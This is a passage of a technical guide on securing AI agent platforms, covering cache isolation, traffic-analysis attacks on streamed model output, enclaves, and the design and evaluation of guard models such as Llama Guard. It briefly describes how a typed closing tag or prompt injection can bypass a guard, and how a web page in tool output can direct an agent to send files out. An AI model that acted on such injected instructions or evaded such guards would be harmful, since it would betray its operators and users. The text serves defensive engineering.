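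Separate caches lose the saving on text that all customers share. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a more selective defence, describes the same drawback. For agents the loss is small. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a token to the cache and 0.1 times to read it. The run in the earlier 30-call example writes 63,000 tokens to the cache and reads 957,000, which costs as much as 63,000 × 1.25 + 957,000 × 0.1 ≈ 174,000 tokens at the normal price. If another customer had already cached the 5,000-token system prompt and tool definitions, sharing that cache would save the equivalent of 5,000 × (1.25 − 0.1) = 5,750 tokens. Isolation therefore adds about 3% to the input bill for a long run, and a larger percentage for short ones.

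### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption leaves the size and timing of packets visible. When a provider streams a response a few tokens at a time, the packet sizes reveal the lengths of the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) that an observer could recognise a topic even when providers sent several tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted responses and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and timing. They tested the classifiers on wordings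 not in the training data.

The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% here because nearly half the data was about money laundering. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives 98% for those 17, but its table supports only 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

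A real observer would see far fewer conversations about the topic, so the researchers estimated precision for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision.

That projection is weaker than it sounds. For several models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would cause that drop, so "100%" probably means that a test of roughly that size produced no false alarms. Such a result is compatible with up to 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, which would far outnumber the one real target. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their estimates conservatively. An observer who follows one person over many conversations could do better, because repeated flags are less likely to be due to chance.

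#### The fixes

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to deploy fixes, and some never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response, and Mistral does something similar. McDonald and Bar Or tested three possible fixes on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it was resistant to the fixes.

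| Fix | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding hides sizes but not timing. Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical against its padded service. That may be right for rare topics, where most alarms would be false, but a score of 92.9% shows that the padded traffic still carries a lot of information.

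#### Patterns in agents' traffic

Agent traffic reveals more, because each kind of task produces its own pattern of calls. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. From encrypted traffic alone, a classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 67–78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. After the researchers removed all information about sizes, it was still right 54–59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide what a team of agents is doing.

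These figures probably overstate the danger to a commercial platform. All the agents used the same small model on a local server, the classifier only had to choose among ten tasks specified in advance, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each task began and ended. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised differently from those it was tested on. A platform that runs many customers' agents from the same servers also mixes their traffic, which makes each task harder to isolate. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that an observer needs a suitable position on the network and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider.

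The simplest defence is to turn streaming off, which Microsoft recommends to worried users. An unattended agent loses little, because the harness usually needs the complete tool call before it can act. Without streaming, an observer can still see roughly how long each response is and how long it took. Platforms that show text to a waiting person may prefer to keep streaming and choose a provider that pads its responses.

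### Enclaves and attestation

All the measures so far let at least one outside company read the prompt. Hardware enclaves can prevent some of these companies from reading it. The platform first needs proof that it is talking to a real enclave running the right code, which attestation provides in three stages.

The processor or cloud system first takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave. Changing one byte of the program changes the hash. The processor or cloud system then issues a quote, a document that contains the measurement and is signed with a key built into the hardware platform. The quote also includes a random number that the client just supplied, which proves that the quote is new, and a fingerprint of the enclave's encryption certificate, which ties the quote to the current connection.

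The client is responsible for verification. It checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurement, the random number and the certificate with the values it expects. It should send data only if every check passes.

A valid attestation quote shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. To check that, someone has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the same measurement as the one in the quote. This is realistic only if the program is small and everyone who builds it from the same source gets an identical file.

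#### The AEGIS router

Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, an enclave-based router, in June 2026. The client's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where code forwards each request to the provider and returns the response, both unchanged. An ordinary server handles login, billing and the choice of provider account, and exchanges only short control messages with the enclave. The server can choose a provider from a list built into the enclave's code, but it cannot add addresses to that list.

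In AEGIS, a small program on the client's side verifies the enclave before releasing the first prompt, whereas some earlier enclave gateways let clients check only after they had sent their data. AEGIS also suits streamed tool calls because it protects each piece of the response as it arrives. A signature over the whole response arrives too late for an agent that acts on the first part.

The trusted code is 851 lines long. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source enclave gateway. In a pilot test of whether users could realistically check the code, the researchers planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, although a malicious author would hide faults more carefully than the researchers did.

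AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack tested: altered commands, substituted packages, changes that start only on a trigger, and theft of secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, with 2.0 coming from the enclave and the rest from ordinary forwarding. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request. A run of 30 requests that size would take only about 1.6 seconds longer.

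The design has several limits:

- It assumes an honest provider, which still receives the prompt in plain text.
- Provider keys stay on the ordinary server. An intruder there could not read prompts but could still steal the keys, as in the attacks on LiteLLM.
- The router's operator is better placed than an outside observer to analyse packet sizes and timing, because every connection passes through the router. Padding inside the enclave would help, but the researchers did not build it.
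- Physical attacks on the enclave are outside its threat model.

#### Running the model inside an enclave

Some companies go further and run the model itself in an enclave, so that the host cannot read prompts either. The client verifies the host's software before sending anything, much as with AEGIS. The main drawback, as Xie and colleagues point out, is that customers can use only the models the service hosts. The software is also much larger than a router's, so customers are less able to check it themselves. Phala, which sells enclave-based inference, was among the hosts that reported a compromise in November 2026, so an enclave label alone is not enough.

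Enclave hardware has failed before. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX enclaves by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used an inexpensive probe on a server's memory connections to recover attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a convincing quote for a program that isn't running in an enclave.

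An attack like TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. Enclaves therefore protect well against a router operator who rents machines from a large cloud company, and less well against a small host that owns its machines. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a platform that uses it trusts Amazon instead of the router's operator. Before paying for enclave hosting, a platform should ask who can physically reach the machines and whether the attestation quote proves where they are.

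### Running an open-weight model in-house

A platform can avoid outside model companies by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and running it on machines the platform owns or rents. No provider or router then receives the prompts, and there is no provider retention policy to check. If the platform rents the machines, the cloud company could still read the prompts unless the platform also uses enclaves.

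A platform that hosts its own model takes over the provider's security work. It has to patch the model server, keep it off the public internet, where attackers scan for such servers, and decide what to log. It also faces problems that the large providers have already addressed. obormot found that popular model servers share cached prompts between customers by default. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) confirmed the timing leak on a later version of vLLM, where a cached request took 22% of the normal time. vLLM can stop one customer's request from matching another's by adding a secret value for each customer to the cache's lookup key, but the platform has to set this up. Streaming from a self-hosted model also leaks information if the traffic crosses a network that someone else can watch. Pouryousef and colleagues studied only self-hosted models.

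Cost depends mainly on how busy the servers are. Suppose a suitable server costs $480 a day and the platform currently pays $2 per million input tokens. The 30-call run uses the equivalent of about 174,000 full-price input tokens, which cost about 35 cents. The server would break even at around 1,400 runs a day. Including output tokens would lower that number, and including staff would raise it. A platform with uneven demand also pays for the server while it sits idle.

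The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Small differences matter more for agents than for chatbots because errors accumulate over a run. If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete a 30-step run 86% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 74% of the time. For short, well-defined jobs, such as extracting fields from a form, the gap may not matter.

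Many platforms will do best with a mix of local and outside models. A local model can read the most sensitive documents and extract the facts a task needs, and the platform can send only those facts to a stronger outside model. This works only if the harness controls which files each model can open, because if the outside model can request the original document through a tool, the document will end up in its prompt.

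## How a guard model such as Llama Guard classifies text

Redaction and enclaves limit who can read a prompt, but they don't stop a customer from asking an agent to write malware, or the model from producing a harmful answer. Many platforms therefore run a guard model alongside the main one to label text as allowed or not. Meta has published a family of guard models called Llama Guard since December 2023, and several later guards work in much the same way.

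Llama Guard is a language model that classifies conversations by whether they break a written policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for this task. The policy is part of the prompt, so a platform can change it without retraining the model.

### From conversation to label

The harness first puts the conversation into a template with four parts. This shortened version uses three of Llama Guard 4's categories and a harmless request.

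| Part | Text in this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the customer's messages for unsafe content under the categories below. |
| Categories | S2: Non-Violent Crimes. S7: Privacy. S14: Code Interpreter Abuse. |
| Conversation | One customer message: "Rename report.txt to summary.txt." |
| Output format | Judge only the last customer message. Write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If unsafe, list the category codes on the second line. |

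The guard should generate "safe", and the harness then passes the request to the main model. If the customer had asked how to break into a neighbour's email account, the guard should have generated "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S2", the code for non-violent crimes, because Meta's description of that category includes hacking.

The same guard can check the main model's replies if the harness changes the wording of the task. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the harness must leave out the reply when it checks a customer's message, and include both the message and the reply when it checks a reply. A reply such as "Yes, that would work" can't be judged without the question it answers.

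Tags in the template mark where the categories and the conversation begin and end. Meta writes these tags in ordinary text, so a customer could type the closing tag and make the rest of a message look like part of the template. The harness should remove such tags from messages before inserting them into the template. This won't stop every attack, and Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection could alter or bypass the guard's judgement.

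### The score and the threshold

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could generate next, and converts the logits into probabilities. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in the first Llama Guard, and the label comes first in its output. The harness can therefore use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. If *z*ᵤ and *z*ₛ are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", then

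score = *p*(unsafe) / (*p*(unsafe) + *p*(safe)) = 1 / (1 + e^(*z*ₛ − *z*ᵤ))

Dividing by the sum leaves out the small probability of any other token. The harness flags the text if the score reaches a threshold the platform chose.

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.28 and "safe" 0.70. The score is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.70) ≈ 0.29. A harness that reads only the generated label will normally get "safe", the more likely token, so relying on the label amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. A homework helper for children might use a threshold of 0.2 and block the message. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

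The harness needs access to token probabilities to do this, and not all guard software provides them. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation describes a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that returns the label and categories without a score. The harness also has to read the probabilities at the label's position, which is not the first token if that version of the guard writes a line break before the label.

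The score covers the whole policy. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt. Scoring 14 categories this way takes 14 calls. A prompt cache saves little computation, because the category list comes before the conversation, and the guard has to process the conversation again whenever the list changes.

### Training data for the first Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues took the first human message from each conversation in a public Anthropic dataset about harmful topics. One of Meta's Llama models then wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Members of Meta's red team, who attack models to find their weaknesses, labelled each message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category.

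The Llama Guard dataset contained 13,997 pairs of messages and replies, three quarters of them used for training. The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs, so a platform with good labelled data could afford to adapt a guard of this size.

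About 48% of the messages were unsafe, far more than most platforms would see, so the same score implies a lower chance of harm on most platforms. Suppose a guard's scores are accurate probabilities for data like this, and only 1% of a platform's messages are unsafe. A message that scores 0.9 has 9 to 1 odds of being unsafe in the training data but only about 1 to 10 on the platform, or a 9% chance. A platform should therefore choose its threshold using its own traffic and not read 0.9 as "90% likely to be harmful".

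The researchers changed the training examples in two ways to teach the guard to apply only the categories in the prompt. In some examples, they removed categories that the text didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A message about making drugs was therefore labelled unsafe only when the list included controlled substances. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorise what each number meant.

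### Llama Guard 4

Later versions added support for images and for more languages and categories. Llama Guard 3 came in three sizes: an 8-billion-parameter text model, an 11-billion-parameter model that also took images, and a 1-billion-parameter model for small devices. Meta released Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). It has 12 billion parameters and handles text with one or more images.

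*Llama Guard 4 12B* describes how Meta made the guard model from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger general model. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, and many of its layers contain a shared block that processes every token, 16 other blocks called experts, and a router that chooses among the experts. Meta deleted the routers and experts and kept the shared blocks, which left a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Without further general training, Meta then trained this smaller model to classify content, using data from two Llama Guard 3 models, new examples with several images, and more text in languages other than English. The training data had about three text-only examples for every one with images.

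Thirteen of the 14 categories are based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks:

- S1–S4: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, and child sexual exploitation
- S5–S8: defamation, specialized advice, privacy, and intellectual property
- S9–S13: indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections

Meta added category S14, code interpreter abuse, for tool calls. It covers attempts to overload a system, escape from a container or gain higher privileges, and it works only on text. S14 is the most relevant category for an agent platform, but Meta's published accuracy figures average only S1 to S13, so they don't measure how well the guard detects this abuse.

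Some other categories depend on facts the guard may not have. Meta notes that judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims can require current knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these risks matter a lot.

### Removing and rewriting categories

The default categories don't suit every platform. S6 covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice, so a platform whose agents help accountants would probably have to remove it. S7 covers sensitive personal information, which customer-service agents routinely handle.

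Removing a category can also allow too much. A platform for security testers might drop S2 because it includes hacking, but S2 also covers fraud, theft and drug dealing. The platform would do better to rewrite S2's description to permit tests of systems the customer is authorised to test. The guard still can't verify that authorisation, so the platform has to check it elsewhere, for instance when the customer signs up.

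Inan and colleagues tried two ways of giving the guard a new policy without retraining it. The first put the new categories in the prompt, with or without descriptions. The second also added two to four examples per category, including safe ones that looked unsafe. On a test set that OpenAI had built around its own policy, the guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with examples added. The gain is small, and the extra examples lengthen every check.

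### What Meta offers now

Meta's *Moderations* describes a Llama API endpoint that checked user input and model output with models based on Llama Guard. IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) reported that Meta would close the whole Llama API on 6 July 2026, keep the Llama models available for download, and direct users to other hosts.

Three days after the closing date, Meta announced Muse Spark 1.1, a model for agents, in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta sells access to Muse models through the Meta Model API. In August 2026, the API reference menu in Meta's *Models* had no entry for moderation. In September, Meta's developer site still listed its Llama protection tools, below the Muse products. Llama Guard 4 is therefore still available, but it dates from April 2025, and platforms have to run it themselves or find another company that runs it.

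Llama Guard may have few hosting options left. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists the model at $0.18 per million tokens. Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* also lists a price but says the model isn't available on the company's serverless API, which customers can call without renting a dedicated server. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists the older 8-billion-parameter model at $0.48 per million input tokens.

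Running the model in-house requires accepting the Llama 4 licence. Products that contain the model must display "Built with Llama", and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 was released need separate permission from Meta.

### Other guard designs

Newer guards differ in who writes the policy, whether the guard reasons before it answers, and when it checks the text.

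Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes its two variants, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative variant works like Llama Guard but has a third label, "controversial". A platform can choose how strict to be by blocking or allowing controversial text, without setting a numerical threshold. For replies, this variant also labels whether the main model refused. This helps distinguish harmful replies from refusals that discuss a harmful topic, which a simpler guard may flag.

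Qwen3Guard uses Qwen's own categories. According to OVHcloud's *Safety first*, they include "politically sensitive topics", which covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. Before using Qwen3Guard, a platform that serves journalists or historians should check how the guard applies this category.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, has no built-in list of categories. The platform operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether the text violates it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page describes a wrapper that sends the policy as the system message and adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The written reasoning helps a reviewer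 understand a decision, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Both versions have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's own finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks than reasoning guards with flexible policies. A reasoning guard is most useful when the platform has few labelled examples or changes its policy often.

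Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral, applies a written policy and answers quickly. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, the platform writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the guard answers with one token, "yes" or "no". The probabilities of the two tokens give a score between zero and one. Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, nearly 4,000 times as many as Meta collected for the first Llama Guard. Mistral compared it with models including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B, which is a similar size.

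Model providers also sell or give away moderation as a service. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free endpoint that returns a score for each of 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can also return these scores with a normal model response. OpenAI's moderation doesn't block anything itself, so the harness has to read the scores and decide what to block. If moderation fails, the response contains an error in place of the scores, and the platform has to choose in advance whether to stop or continue.

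| Guard | Who sets the policy | What it returns | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, though the platform can edit it | Label and category codes | Whole message |
| Qwen3Guard, generative | Qwen | One of three labels, a category, and whether the model refused | Whole message |
| Qwen3Guard, stream | Qwen | One of three labels and a category | Every token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The platform | Reasoning, then a verdict | Whole message |
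| Shieldstral | The platform | A score for one question | Whole message |
| OpenAI moderation | OpenAI | A flag and score for each category | Whole message |

A drawback of hosted scores is that they can change when the provider updates the model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that platforms may need to recalibrate their thresholds. If a platform runs downloaded weights instead, the scores change only when the platform changes something.

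### Where the filters sit

An input filter checks text before the main model's answer can have any effect, and an output filter checks the answer before anyone sees it or any tool acts on it. An input filter can stop a harmful request before the platform pays for a response, while an output filter lets the main model try to handle the request safely, for example by offering help to someone who mentions suicide. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced harmful results more than output filtering but also led to more refusals.

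Meta designed both filters for a conversation between two parties. In an agent loop, most new text comes from tools, but Llama Guard's template has roles only for the user and the agent. A web page that tells the agent to send a file to a stranger may also fall under none of the 14 categories. Meta makes a separate classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for such attacks, which a later section covers. OpenAI's moderation of generated responses includes tool arguments and results that appear in the conversation but excludes tool names, descriptions and schemas, so it would not check a harmful instruction in a tool's description.

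### Checking streamed text

Streaming makes output filtering harder because people start reading before the response is complete. A platform can hold back the whole response until the guard has checked it, which removes the benefit of streaming. It can instead show the text immediately and retract it if the guard flags it, but the reader may already have read or copied it. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the full response, so a platform that uses them has to choose between these two options.

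Qwen3Guard's stream variant checks every token as it arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one classifier for the customer's prompt and another for the response, both attached to the same model. If the response classifier flags a token, the platform can stop the response there. A platform that gets text from an outside API must first convert it into Qwen's tokens, because different models split text differently.

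Token-by-token checking creates many chances for a false alarm. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) counted a whole response as unsafe if it triggered an alarm at any point. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 500-token response would be flagged about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Real checks overlap heavily and are far from independent, so the true figure should be lower, but a small per-token error rate can still interrupt many harmless responses.

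*SentGuard* (2026) takes a middle course and checks the response after each sentence. While the main model writes the next sentence, the guard checks everything before it, and the reader sees only sentences that have passed. The delay is roughly the time it takes to write one sentence and check it. At the same 0.1% error rate per check, only about 2.5% of 25-sentence responses would trigger a false alarm. However, each check processes all the earlier sentences again unless the server caches its previous work. Without caching, the guard would process 6,500 tokens of response text instead of 500 for a response of 25 sentences with 20 tokens each.

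*SentGuard* was also trained on unfinished responses. A guard trained only on complete responses may misjudge a fragment, such as the opening of a warning that describes the danger first.

The harness should never run a tool call before the check finishes, because it can't undo a file deletion or unsend an email. It has to wait for the complete call anyway, so checking it first adds little delay.

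### Delay and cost

A guard that produces only a label is quick, but the delay adds up because agents make many calls. If each check takes 0.2 seconds, checking the input and output of each call in a 30-call run adds 30 × 0.4 = 12 seconds. The harness can roughly halve this delay by running the input check at the same time as the main model and holding the response until both finish. However, the provider then receives the prompt even if the guard rejects it, so a check meant to keep private data from leaving the platform has to finish before the prompt is sent.

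A guard model that writes out its reasoning takes much longer than one that doesn't. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, 30 checks add at least 90 seconds. TechInformed notes that delay and computing costs can limit always-on use of gpt-oss-safeguard, although the smaller version fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI used up to 16% of its computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative. Most platforms would do better to run a fast guard on everything and send only text with borderline scores to a reasoning guard.

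The cost of running the guard depends mainly on how much history it processes. In the earlier 30-call example, the harness sent 1.02 million tokens in total. Checking the full history at every step would cost about 18 cents per run at DeepInfra's price, compared with about 35 cents for the main model's input. Checking only the 2,000 new tokens at each step, plus about 500 for the guard's template, would cost 1.4 cents, but it can miss a request that a customer spreads over several harmless-looking messages. Including the customer's last few messages in each check is a reasonable compromise, since they are usually short compared with tool results.

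### Hosted and local guards

A guard model hosted by another company lets that company read whatever the platform sends it. If the guard checks every prompt, its host sees nearly as much as the model provider does. The platform's operator therefore has to ask the host the same questions about data retention, location and subcontractors as the model provider, add it to the list of sub-processors where GDPR applies, and include its route in canary tests. Using OpenAI's moderation to check prompts for Claude, for example, gives OpenAI text that would otherwise have gone only to Anthropic, while using it with OpenAI's own models adds no new company.

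Redacting text before sending it to a hosted guard reduces data exposure. A request for help with a burglary is still recognisable after the address is replaced with "ADDRESS_1". Redaction works less well for the privacy category, because the filter has already removed what the guard is supposed to detect.

If the platform runs a guard on its own machines, no additional company reads the prompts, but the platform has to do the same kind of work as it would to host its main model. The weights of a 12-billion-parameter model take up about 24 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, plus memory for the conversation. Smaller guards, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 or the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, need far less.

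A guard that runs locally can still leak customer text through its logs, as in the earlier case of LiteLLM's guardrails. A reasoning guard may also quote that text in its explanation. For most decisions, the platform needs to keep only the score, the category, the guard's version and a reference to the session.

### Filters the provider already runs

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, and many also run their own classifiers on API traffic. These enforce the provider's rules, which may differ from the platform's. For example, a provider has no reason to stop a bank's customer-service agent from recommending a competitor. The platform usually can't see the provider's scores or change its thresholds, and the filters may change when the platform switches models. If it switches to a backup open-weight model on its own server, the platform's guard may be the only filter.

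Screening requests with a guard model before they reach the provider can also reduce how much customer data the provider keeps. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under zero data retention (ZDR), so blocking a clearly abusive request before it leaves the platform can prevent that retention. The provider's filter will still flag some requests that the guard allows.

A platform's guard model and the provider's filter together catch more harmful requests than either does alone, but usually fewer than they would if their mistakes were independent. If the guard misses 30% of harmful requests and the provider's filter misses 20%, independent mistakes would let only 6% past both. If the guard also misses everything the provider's filter misses, 20% get through, and the guard adds no protection. The true figure is probably in between, because guards are trained on similar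 data and tend to fail on the same unusual wording. Using both filters also blocks more harmless requests, since either can stop one. The harness should record which filter stopped a request, because the platform can adjust only its own.

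## Measuring whether a guard model works on the platform's traffic

Before a platform lets a guard model block anything, its operators need to know how often the guard is wrong. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both rates depend on the platform's policy, its customers' languages and the work its agents do, so published benchmarks give only a first estimate.

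### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a platform's agents make 100,000 model calls a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the harmful calls. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

This share, the guard's precision, depends heavily on how common harmful calls are (the base rate). The same guard's precision would be 48% with 1,000 harmful calls a day and about 1% with 10. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar arithmetic for defences against deepfakes, recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because operators rarely know the true one.

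Low precision also shows up in real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on 3,000 unfiltered prompts from users of Polish language models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged about 323 of them. Human reviewers, applying Llama Guard's own categories, agreed with about 44 of those flags, a precision of 13.6%. The team's own Polish guard had a precision of 77.7%. However, a guard can achieve high precision by flagging very little, and the test doesn't show how much harm each guard missed because the reviewers looked only at texts that at least one guard had flagged.

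False alarms are more disruptive with agents because the harness may check every step. If each step of a harmless 30-step task has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% of such tasks will have at least one. The table shows how a hypothetical guard would perform at four thresholds on the platform with 100 harmful calls in 100,000.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Precision | Harmless 30-step tasks interrupted |
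|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 2% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, errors within a task are correlated because the whole task concerns one subject and later steps often repeat earlier text. If the guard flagged either every step of a task or none, a 1% false positive rate would interrupt only 1% of harmless tasks.

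Most platforms will be somewhere in between. Suppose security testers run 5% of the tasks, and the guard flags 15% of their harmless calls but only 0.26% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, and the guard interrupts about 12% of harmless tasks instead of 26%. But it interrupts 99% of the security testers' tasks, and retrying won't help them much. A platform should therefore count interruptions per task and per customer group as well as per call.

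Correlated errors also limit detection, because a guard that misses a phrase once will probably miss it whenever it recurs. If the guard instead had an independent 20% chance of catching each harmful step, it would catch at least one step in 99.9% of tasks with 30 harmful steps.

### Building a test set

The platform should start with a written policy clear enough that two people applying it to the same item usually reach the same answer. The policy has to define what the guard is judging, such as a single message or a message with its recent history, and give examples that break each rule and examples that don't. If the guard takes its policy from the prompt, the people labelling the test set should use the same text.

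Next, the platform samples real traffic at random and has people label it. Nearly all of the sample will be harmless, so it works well for measuring false positives. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for canaries, a guard that raises no false alarm on 3,000 harmless items has a false positive rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Staff must read customers' text to label it, so the platform needs customers' permission and should redact identifiers first where the policy allows.

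A random sample contains too few harmful calls to be much use for measuring detection. In the example, the guard passes 98,911 calls, of which 10 are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 of those calls would probably contain no harmful ones. To find more, the platform can sample more heavily from calls that scored just below the threshold, add confirmed abuse reports, and ask testers to write harmful requests in the style of its customers. Testers' requests may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so the platform should report results for them separately. A measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 harmful items and about 2 points with 1,000.

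The platform then splits the labelled items into two parts, using one to adjust the policy's wording and choose a threshold, and holding out the other to measure the final result. It should split by customer and date, not by message. Agents resend their history with every call, so a random split by message would put nearly identical text in both parts and make the guard look better than it is.

### Choosing a threshold

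For each labelled item, the harness records the guard's score, which it can calculate from token probabilities as described in the previous section. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one.

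AUROC is useful for comparing guards, but a platform runs its guard at one threshold, usually one where false positives are rare. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors at false positive limits of 5% and 1%, and treats 1% as closer to real deployment. Even 1% is probably too high for a 30-step agent that stops at every flag.

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If staff review every flag and can handle 200 a day, the platform can use the table's threshold of 0.8, although the guard will miss 30 of the 100 harmful calls. If a flag only triggers a slower second guard, the platform can use 0.5. If the second guard clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the correct flags, the 1,089 flags shrink to about 185, of which 46% are correct. The improvement will be smaller if the two guards make the same mistakes.

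When Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated the crime category of their smaller guard, the false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But the detection rate on a separate set of harmful prompts, almost all about crime, also fell, from 70% to 56%.

### Testing again after a model change

A classifier's threshold can stop working after an update even if the classifier still ranks items as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a related release without changing the probe.

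The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In another test, the probe became too permissive, and its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test, so a platform that tracked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

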